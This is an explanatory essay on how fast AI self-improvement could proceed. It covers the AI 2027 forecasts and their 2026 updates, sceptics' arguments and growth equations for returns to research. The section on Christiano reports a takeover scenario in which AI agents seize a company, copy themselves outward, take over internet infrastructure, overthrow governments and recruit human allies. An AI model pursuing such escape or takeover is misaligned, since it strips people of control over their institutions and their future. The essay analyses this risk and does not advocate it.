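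The order affects how much warning people would get. Chip factories are enormous, expensive and hard to hide, and their supply chain runs through many countries. A takeoff that had to wait for them would be slow enough for outsiders to follow. A software intelligence explosion could happen inside one company's data centres without anyone outside noticing, so a takeoff with no jump could still be close to a foom.

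### A century in a decade

Forethought's paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the cost of running an AI of a given ability fell about tenfold a year, while the stock of chips available for running AI grew about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these rates allow the number of AIs doing research to grow 25-fold a year, before counting any improvement in their ability. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

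Suppose that AI contributes 1% of the world's research effort today and humans contribute the rest. At those growth rates, AI's share would be about 20% after one year and about 85% after two. The growth rate never changes, but a government that saw the 1% and decided to wait two years would find that humans had become a small minority of the research workforce.

Effort isn't the same as progress. The paper predicts that mathematics and computer science will speed up most, and that fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, will speed up less. Even so, it concludes that AI would probably bring about a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years.

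To show what that would be like, the paper compresses the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade. Scientists discover nuclear fission in 1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. The president's brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made in 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

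People themselves would not speed up. For them, the paper suggests, it would be like living through the century at its ordinary pace while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This is the main reason to think a takeoff is dangerous even without a jump. Elections, treaties and safety research would have to deal with ten times as many developments a year, and people might have only a year to correct a mistake they would once have had a decade to correct.

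### "AI 2027" and its revisions

The most detailed description of such a takeoff is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company whose AI systems take over its research in stages. For each stage, the scenario gives a multiplier for how much faster the company improves its algorithms than it could with human researchers alone.

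| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Speed of research on algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, which can do the work of the best programmers | March 2027 | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher, which can do the work of the best AI scientists | August 2027 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, far better than any human at AI research | November 2027 | 250 times |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 times |

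A multiplier of 25 means the company makes about half a year's progress on algorithms in a week. AI progress as a whole speeds up by less, because the supply of chips doesn't grow 25 times faster. Each milestone makes the next one come sooner, so the first step takes five months and the last takes one. All of this happens within a year, but the company passes through every stage in order.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65% of that pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Their group, the AI Futures Project, then moved its forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo,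 Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, the group moved its dates only slightly, but began to base them on how much AI was speeding up programmers (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

The November update was much larger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put Anthropic five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

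Different methods gave them different dates:

- their main model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, had a median of February 2027;
- a simpler extrapolation of AI's "research taste", meaning its judgment about which experiments are worth doing, gave July or September 2027;
- Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it had automated pointed to late 2027;
- self-reported gains in researchers' productivity pointed to mid-2028.

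The main model's date moved later when they also required it to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

These forecasts deserve some caution. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November at less than 4%. The group looked for the reason but reached no firm conclusion. A model that has just failed so badly is an unreliable basis for predicting the next year, even if its correction is in the right direction. The earliest dates also depend on METR's estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

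AI was behind *AI 2027*'s predictions on most measures in the summer and ahead of them in November, but the two comparisons covered different things. The summer grades were mostly for quantities such as test scores, while the November figure was for the speed of research itself. Yudkowsky's warning about smooth curves applies here too, since progress on one kind of measure gave little notice of progress on the other.

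Others moved in the same direction, but not as far. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) put the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows down. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat less likely than not, and in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he worried that some people were now treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the default. On Patel's (2026) podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo put the odds of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at better than even, while the economist Ege Erdil put them at about 20%. Both thought even the lower figure called for a serious plan.

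### Christiano's warning

Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2026, and that November he gave three public lectures in Toronto. He began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By "takeover" he meant that AI systems would run the world as humans do now, and that even the American president could not stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

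He was more specific in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that the world had moved from a hypothetical risk to "a pretty severe risk even over the next 6-12 months". Asked for a number, he said "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. His 10% figure allows for the possibility that they do. If they raced ahead without precautions, he thought the risk of takeover would be significantly higher than 10%.

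Christiano worried most about the automation of AI research. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises his scenario, in which a group of AI agents inside a company gains control of the company and copies itself to the outside world. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the government. In one of the lectures, he added that such systems could recruit human allies and spread confusion about who was to blame, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*.

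Part of Christiano's evidence came from mathematics, where, he argued, AI systems had produced more advances during October 2026 than people had in the previous decade. Scott (2026), in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, quotes him asking "what if the same thing happened in machine learning". Christiano conceded that machine learning is messier and depends more on compute. This matters because checking a proof takes little compute, while testing an idea about AI may mean training a large model. But AI companies are putting far more money into automating their own research than anyone ever put into automating mathematics.

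As in 2018, Christiano describes a process that speeds up as AI does more of the research, with no secret ingredient that one project stumbles on. He still expects warning signs, and believes they have arrived, because the last few months had brought "roughly the things we might expect to see" before something very bad. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano is happy with many of his past predictions. Mowshowitz thought Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing.

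But Christiano's one-in-three scenario departs from *Takeoff Speeds* on timing, which was central to the essay. World output grows by only about 13% in four years at its present rate, so if superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027, it will come before output has doubled within four years. The takeoff could still count as "slow" under his test if the economy then took years to catch up with the laboratories, but the essay's point was that AI would already have transformed the world before superintelligence arrived. Christiano now thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre might be beyond human control, and such a system would not need the economy to have been transformed first.

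He also no longer counts on progress being slow enough to give people time. He told Patel there was "very little chance" of a transition "that looks smooth", and that people would probably have to slow it down on purpose. Speaking as a private citizen, he called on AI companies to pause work on better training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. Constantin (2026) quotes him in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* as saying, "I think they should stop that right now." He argued that a company that discovered its AI was dangerous might be unable to slow down safely if a rival could steal its methods and carry on.

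## The case for slow progress or no explosion

Many people who doubt that AI will foom accept much of the case for it. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) divides that case into three forecasts: AI will automate most AI research within a few years, superintelligence will quickly follow, and the world will change radically soon after that. Sceptics mostly reject the predicted speed of these changes rather than their direction. Their reasons differ widely, so an answer to one sceptic may not address the others.

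### Ability as a stock of small parts

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, thinks that ability comes mainly from a huge stock of facts, skills and tools that people built up piece by piece. A clever new design for a mind would replace very little of it. A maker of jet engines buys its steel, electricity and software from other firms, because it would fall far behind if it made everything itself. Hanson expects AI projects to depend on others in the same way. A project that found an improvement would sell it, and rivals would copy what they could not buy, so he doesn't expect one project to get far ahead of the rest.

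Robin Hanson says in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that academic progress, judged by how often researchers cite each paper, isn't "lumpy" in any field, meaning it doesn't come in large chunks. Studies of innovation likewise find many small improvements and only an occasional bigger one. If AI resembles other fields, human-level AI is unlikely to arrive without much warning.

Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is the board game Go. Human experts learn it from stronger players and a vast record of past games, and the program AlphaGo also started from that record. Less than two years later, its successor AlphaGo Zero started with no human games and within three days taught itself to play far better than any person. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky asked why a more general system couldn't overtake human science in the same way.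 One possible reason is that Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every game. Engineers and doctors learned much of what they know from the physical world, where nobody can repeat events that quickly.

Language models have since provided some support for each side. They get most of their ability from an enormous quantity of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated content, but each company trains its model on that content in bulk instead of trading for it piece by piece. The industry is also fairly concentrated. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* describes two or perhaps three laboratories consolidating into an oligopoly. But Kapoor and Narayanan, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, think that adversaries, especially states, can match the most advanced systems within months. That is closer to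 Hanson's picture than to a runaway leader, unless self-improvement widens the gap.

Hanson's timetable has fared worse. He told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and that the AI boom of the time looked no different from earlier ones. AI systems were producing major new mathematics by late 2026, so his estimate of a century is now very hard to defend. He could still be right that progress comes in small pieces, even if they are arriving much sooner than he thought.

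### The growth that an explosion needs

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He doubts that self-improving AI would then quickly become hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as an average person.

Ordinary growth, even when exponential, is too slow to produce an explosion. A thousandfold gain takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years at a doubling every two years. Most defenders of an explosion therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows more than a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

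Thorstad cites world population as a warning. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026 if its hyperbolic growth continued. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

He expects AI to slow down too, partly because good ideas become harder to find. Research is like fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. AI researchers might be better at finding ideas, but they too would be left with the harder ones. Bottlenecks could also slow progress. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth doesn't speed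 up, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Energy, materials and the laws of physics set further limits.

Much of the dispute turns on Bostrom's ratio of design effort to difficulty. Let *I* be the system's intelligence, and suppose that it does its own design work, so that effort is proportional to *I*. If difficulty stays constant, growth is only exponential. But if difficulty falls in proportion as intelligence rises, so that it equals 1/*I*, then in suitable units

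$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{I}{1/I} = I^2$$

and *I* becomes infinite in a finite time. Bostrom justified the falling difficulty by supposing that computer systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was nowhere near constant. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep chips improving at the same pace rose about eighteenfold. He adds that chip capacity is not intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

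The eighteenfold rise in research effort is weaker evidence against an explosion than it looks. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times over that period, while effort doubled about four times, so capacity doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips they designed, as in Yudkowsky's example, their effort would have grown faster than the difficulty of the research, and progress would have accelerated.

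Thorstad's argument depends heavily on his claim that useful ability grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains. But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. In chess, a 400-point ratings lead means scoring about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and an 800-point lead means about a hundred to one. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. There is no agreed unit of intelligence, so it is hard to show either that intelligence will explode or that it won't.

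Thorstad's argument is stronger when he asks for evidence that rapid growth would last. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that Alan Turing was only slightly more able than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The same objection applies to METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. The estimate is good evidence that a feedback loop has started, but it covers too short a time to show how long the acceleration will continue.

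Thorstad also concedes that diminishing returns may not stop research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge, and a catastrophe might not require a thousandfold gain. He says that anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction without an explosion must show that AI could still get far enough ahead, that less extraordinary powers would be enough to destroy humanity, and that the danger is close enough to act on now. The forecasts of 2026 have made it much easier to argue that the danger is close enough.

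### Minds and their surroundings

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, thinks the idea of an explosion misunderstands intelligence. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he argues that a brain is only one part of a larger system, which includes a body, a culture and many tools. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. Even today, people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. Chollet compares improving only an AI's "brain" to trying to increase a factory's output by speeding up the conveyor belt.

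Chollet's main evidence against an explosion is science, which he regards as the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI. Each discovery provides tools for the next, and the number of scientists has grown exponentially, yet he doubts that physics advanced more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950. He says in the interview clip *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential* that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

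Chollet had tried to model this earlier, in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He imagined a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers enter the field one at a time, and each picks the most valuable set of discoveries they have enough effort to make. Over 100 simulated trials, the first researcher contributed an average of 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. In a second model, an AI uses every discovery to speed up its search for the next, but each discovery is worth less than the last by a constant factor. Its rate of progress eventually falls toward zero. If people also supply it with exponentially growing computing power, its progress may be linear.

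The result follows almost directly from the assumption. If each discovery is worth half as much as the one before, then all future discoveries together are worth no more than twice the first, however quickly the AI makes them. Chollet acknowledged that an unlimited supply of discoveries would change the outcome, and that progress could be exponential for a while if there were enough big ones to find. His model also allows for an explosion that ends only after AI has far surpassed people. He warned that he had not tested the model against data.

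Yudkowsky makes a similar point about surroundings in his reply to the 2017 essay. He agrees that a mind needs some experience of the world, but not that it must need enough to slow it down much. Even the cleverest chimpanzee never built a rocket, but nobody could have concluded from this that humans wouldn't. The range of human intelligence may be an equally poor guide to what AI can do, because human brains all have nearly the same design. Yudkowsky also imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but still have to wait for their computer experiments. Their work might speed up only fiftyfold, which would still be an enormous change. He broadly accepts that recent science has not accelerated, but blames human bureaucracies.

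The events of 2026 suggest that both are partly right. AI has advanced quickly in mathematics, where a system can do most of the work without leaving the computer, but ordinary jobs have proved harder to automate. In May, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) quoted Chollet as saying that AI still could not perform a single job from 2022 "end-to-end". In November, Epoch AI found that none of six recent models met its standard for employees on any task from its own work. AI research lies between mathematics and ordinary jobs because it depends more on compute than mathematics does, as Christiano conceded.

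### From the laboratory to the world

The most influential recent statement of the slow view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but did so gradually. They predict that AI will take decades to have its full effect, because a new method has to pass through several stages and each has its own speed limit:

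- **Invention.** Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model.
- **Innovation.** Companies turn the method into products, such as an AI code editor.
- **Adoption.** People and organisations decide to use the products, and then slowly change how they work.

Safety is one reason for the delay. Prospect magazine gives two examples. AI systems that predict conditions such as sepsis have often failed in real hospitals, and self-driving cars took longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road. Cotra and Narayanan discuss a related problem in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. Developers need to see how such systems fail in real use, but they have to wait for the failures to occur, and people may not want to be test subjects.

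Narayanan and Kapoor reject a fast takeoff and consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They expect people to stay in charge and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. They present this as the median outcome and admit they can't be certain of it.

Thompson found that the economic data in May 2026 mostly fitted their account. Three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. These figures are evidence against predictions of rapid job losses, but much weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, because the economy might look equally ordinary a few months before one began inside an AI company.

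The main weakness of the argument from slow adoption is that a company can use a new AI system in its own research as soon as the system works, without waiting for hospitals, courts or cautious customers. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, which stresses the same obstacles to adoption, acknowledges that they affect the spread of AI through industry more than the improvement of the models. *AI is not normal technology* also objects to *AI as Normal Technology* on the grounds that gradual early effects do not show that AI will remain comparable to earlier inventions.

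Kapoor and Narayanan made a related concession in May 2026, when they wrote that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their case for safety from misuse therefore rests on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on how well society prepares. A misaligned AI trying to seize power would also be an attacker, so slow adoption would offer little protection against it.

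### The people still in the loop

AI companies already use AI to speed up their research. As CSET's *When AI Builds AI* observes, some people see this as an early stage of Good's feedback loop, while others see ordinary tools in a process that humans still run. (CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.)

In September 2026, Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research and development it had automated. Narayanan welcomed the disclosure but argued that it did not show an intelligence explosion was near. He gave the example of software engineering, where a year earlier people had expected that once AI wrote nearly all of the code, output would explode and engineers would become obsolete. Many teams have now reached that point, but they release software only moderately faster and still need engineers, and it is unclear how much users have gained.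 Narayanan expects much the same in other intellectual work. He thinks people will hand over any task they can specify clearly but will still have to do the hard-to-define work between tasks, which will limit how fast the work gets done overall.

He also describes a "production-progress paradox", in which individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone relies on similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

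But humans remain a bottleneck only as long as AI can't do the remaining work. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) gives a more than 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Narayanan says that human control could break down if the loop closes fully, with no people involved, and suggests that governments regulate this directly. So he is partly predicting that people will stay in the loop and partly recommending that they should, and a company in a hurry might ignore the recommendation.

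Some who expect an explosion agree with him about today's tools. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but says current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less useful at work. He thinks it is naive to assume that a system such as GPT-6 could automate all white-collar jobs.

Reed (2026) argues on different grounds, in *The Goodhart Singularity*, that even full automation of AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Automated researchers need some way to tell whether a change has helped. A computer can check a proof or run a program in moments, but nobody can score political judgement that way, so a system might improve explosively at tasks that are easy to check without improving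 much at others. Such a system could still be dangerous, since breaking into computers also has a clear measure of success.

Sceptics also distrust much of the evidence. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and then redacted what METR considered its most useful evidence, saying it might help competitors. The report appeared two weeks before Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading. Outsiders can't check the redacted evidence, so anyone who relies on METR's estimate has to trust METR.

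Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues raised similar doubts about Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt was thousands of lines long. Google did not release the prompt, code or logs, and did not report checking whether the agents had copied existing software. Kapoor and his colleagues still thought the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

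### An explosion of many minds

In a March 2026 article in *Science*, James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas accept that an intelligence explosion may be coming but reject the idea of a single runaway mind. They argue that intelligence has always been social, and that human abilities grew enormously because language, writing and institutions let people think together. They expect the next explosion to come from large numbers of people and AI systems working in combination, so they want institutions for AI, with checks and balances like those that govern people, as well as better training for individual models.

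This resembles Hanson's position, but his argument is about trade in useful parts, while theirs is about how minds combine. Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet contains a good counterexample. The chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people in a single game, though they coordinated their moves in an online forum and four chess masters led them. Yudkowsky concludes that human brains combine badly because speech is slow. AI systems might combine much better, though this too would take work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests that automated research could depend on better methods of coordinating many agents.

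Yudkowsky thinks it matters little whether an AI is one agent or a hundred if the hundred share a goal. An intelligence explosion involving many AIs would be safer only if some of them kept the others in check on people's behalf, and nobody yet knows whether they would.

### Losing influence step by step

People could lose control of the future even if the sceptics of a fast takeoff are right. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument without assuming an intelligence explosion or a secret plot by AI. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human needs partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI takes over these roles, economies, governments and cultures depend less on people, and people lose influence over them.

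A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a strong reason to keep its people educated, healthy and reasonably content. If AI companies come to provide most of the revenue instead, and machines do the work of the police and the army, the government can neglect its people with little risk to itself. Some states that depend on oil revenue already have this problem. Citizens of a state funded by AI companies might still have the vote, but they could no longer put pressure on the government by going on strike.

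Competition drives the process. A company that keeps human managers when AI is cheaper and better loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that slows down may fall behind its rivals. Losses in one area also lead to losses in others. AI-run companies could use their wealth to influence laws, for example, and AI-written media could make those laws seem reasonable. Every step might look sensible to the person taking it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose power, and that people might eventually be unable to get even what they need to live.

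A serious objection is that people would own the AI systems and could tell them to protect human interests. Obedient systems could warn their owners of what was happening and help stop it, which makes the outcome less likely if alignment succeeds. But an AI that faithfully serves one company will help that company compete, even if the competition harms everyone. Owners would have to agree on limits, and people have often failed to do that when each could gain by breaking the agreement.

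A slow process gives people more chances to change course, but there may be no clear moment when they know they must. Mowshowitz expects that people would gradually lose the ability to change course, but still finds it useful to speak of a point of no return, after which human decisions make no practical difference. People might recognise that point only after passing it.

In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania writes that Hanson himself predicts that artificial life will eventually take over the Earth, and that its rulers are unlikely to be very similar to us. Hanania still considers him much more optimistic than Yudkowsky, in part because Hanson does not say that this must happen within our lifetimes.

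## Whether self-improvement speeds up or fades: the growth models

When AI does AI research, better AI supplies more research effort, but the remaining improvements are harder to find. People who expect an intelligence explosion think the extra effort will outweigh the extra difficulty, while Thorstad and Chollet think the reverse. *Superintelligence 6* explains Bostrom's ratio, which divides the effort going into design ("optimisation power") by the difficulty of improvement ("recalcitrance").

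Nobody knows how to measure either one. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* points out that Bostrom described his own equations as "intended for illustration only". He treated intelligence as a single number to keep them simple. He also expected real growth to fall below the curve by the time a system neared the physical limits of information processing, if not earlier. Later models use quantities that researchers can at least try to estimate.

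### One equation, three kinds of growth

Let *A* stand for the quality of AI software. Most models measure this as efficiency, so *A* doubles when new software can do the same work with half the compute. The usual growth equation is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^p$$

The left side is how fast *A* rises. The constant *k* sets the overall pace, and the exponent *p* determines how much each improvement helps with the next.

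- If *p* is below 1, *A* keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.
- If *p* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth.
- If *p* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The doublings crowd together until the curve turns straight upward, and *A* becomes infinite at a definite date. Mathematicians call that upright line a vertical asymptote.

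Bostrom's ratio gives *p* = 1 if recalcitrance stays constant and *p* = 2 if recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence. Thorstad attacked the second assumption.

Each doubling of *A* multiplies the percentage growth rate by $2^{p-1}$, so the next doubling takes $2^{1-p}$ times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the next nine go as follows:

| *p* | First two doublings together | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
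|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12.9 months | 21 months | 121 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 11.2 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |

Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take about ten years at *p* = 0.8 and under three at *p* = 1.2, yet after the first two doublings the fastest and slowest cases are less than two months apart. An outside observer would need very precise measurements to tell them apart that early. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) makes the related point that the equation alone doesn't show how soon an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth.

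At *p* = 1.2, the infinite series of doublings takes about 46 months in total. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field takes such a prediction literally. Researchers who use the equation mean that it could fit much of the rise before something stops the growth. The 1960 model of world population that Thorstad cites had the same shape, with its asymptote on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s, but the curve had fitted about two thousand years of earlier growth.

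### Where the exponent comes from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research raises productivity. Applied to AI software, it reads

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here *L* is the amount of research labour and δ is each researcher's productivity. The other two symbols represent the two ways research gets less rewarding.

The first, λ, measures how much researchers duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, but if it is 0.8, progress is only 1.74 times as fast.

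The second, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The larger β is, the more labour the next improvement needs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already made and cannot make again: removing duplicated text from web training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

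With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on *A* is 1 − β. That is below 1 whenever ideas are getting harder to find, so progress slows. Thorstad compares this to the same number of people fishing in a pond with fewer fish.

If AI does all the research, the number of researchers also depends on *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research labour is then compute, *C*, multiplied by efficiency:

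$$L = CA$$

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

With the stock of chips held fixed, this is the original growth equation with

$$p = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. For example, suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5. When efficiency doubles, the greater difficulty of finding ideas would by itself cut the percentage growth rate to 71% of what it was. But the doubled workforce multiplies the rate by 1.74, so overall the growth rate rises by about 23%.

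Researchers often use the ratio λ/β instead, and call it the returns to research effort. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At returns of 2, doubling the effort quadruples efficiency, which after full automation also quadruples the research workforce. At returns of 0.5, doubling the effort raises efficiency by only about 41%, and the loop fades. The ratio therefore works much like *k* in Yudkowsky's comparison with Fermi's reactor.

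Readers can easily confuse two quantities that these papers call *r*. Ord uses it for the exponent *p*, while most of the other papers use it for the returns, λ/β. Both have their threshold at 1, but with λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 1.3 and the returns are 1.6.

A more serious problem is that this model increases the number of AI researchers but not their intelligence. Ord says that it describes a "labour explosion", and treats it as a rough lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent whenever that would bring more progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* splits the condition for an explosion into an efficiency part and a capability part, each with its own returns, and requires both returns to be above 1. Returns of 1.5 on efficiency would not produce an explosion if the returns on capability were only 0.8. This stricter condition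 seems the safer assumption, because a company could run any number of copies of GPT-2 without getting much research out of them.

### Estimates of the returns to research

The best-known recent estimates are by Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for Epoch AI. They compared how much research went into computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (a method that trains AI through trial and reward) with how much the software in each field improved. They measured research by counting published papers, and improvement by using existing estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance fell.

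The central estimates of the returns ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold, but the uncertainty was large. For language models, the true value had a 90% probability of being between about 1.1 and 3.2. For the other two fields, the equivalent ranges were 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, so fading returns were quite possible in both.

Paper counts are a weak measure of effort. A count of papers on language, for example, would miss the computer vision research to which residual connections owe much, though the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses that technique. The data on results are no better. Ho and Whitfill had only one average growth rate for each field, so they had to assume that software improved at a constant pace. They suspect that progress may have sped up when companies began building models that reason step by step before answering.

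They also tried a method that doesn't depend on papers. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. With compute weighted at two-thirds and staff at one-third, research inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year, while software efficiency roughly tripled. Those figures put the returns at about 0.96, just under the threshold. This calculation leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly than OpenAI did. If so, total inputs also grew more slowly, and the true returns were higher than 0.96.

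Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and got almost exactly 1. They assumed that research inputs and efficiency each tripled every year. Whitfill is one of the nine authors, so the agreement is less independent than it looks.

The result depends heavily on how fast software has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates from 1.5-fold a year to tenfold, the latter from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Some of the estimates cover only the first stage of training, and others cover the whole process. If inputs tripled each year, 1.5-fold progress would mean returns of about 0.4, and automated research would quickly run down. Tenfold progress would mean returns of about 2.1, which would lead to an explosion.

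Ho and Whitfill concluded that more statistics of this kind would not help much, and that researchers should run experiments. For example, a company could give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much progress each team made.

### Ten times faster in a year and a half

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) used Ho and Whitfill's estimates to work out what returns above 1 would mean in practice. They concluded that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if the returns stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

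The calculation is short. Averaged over the three fields, the central estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by

$$2^{0.39} \approx 1.31$$

Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the last. A tenfold speed-up requires about 8.5 doublings, which Chan and colleagues rounded up to nine. Software efficiency in training now doubles about every 4.5 months, and they took this as the length of the first doubling. All nine then take

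$$4.5 \times \frac{1 - 0.76^9}{1 - 0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}$$

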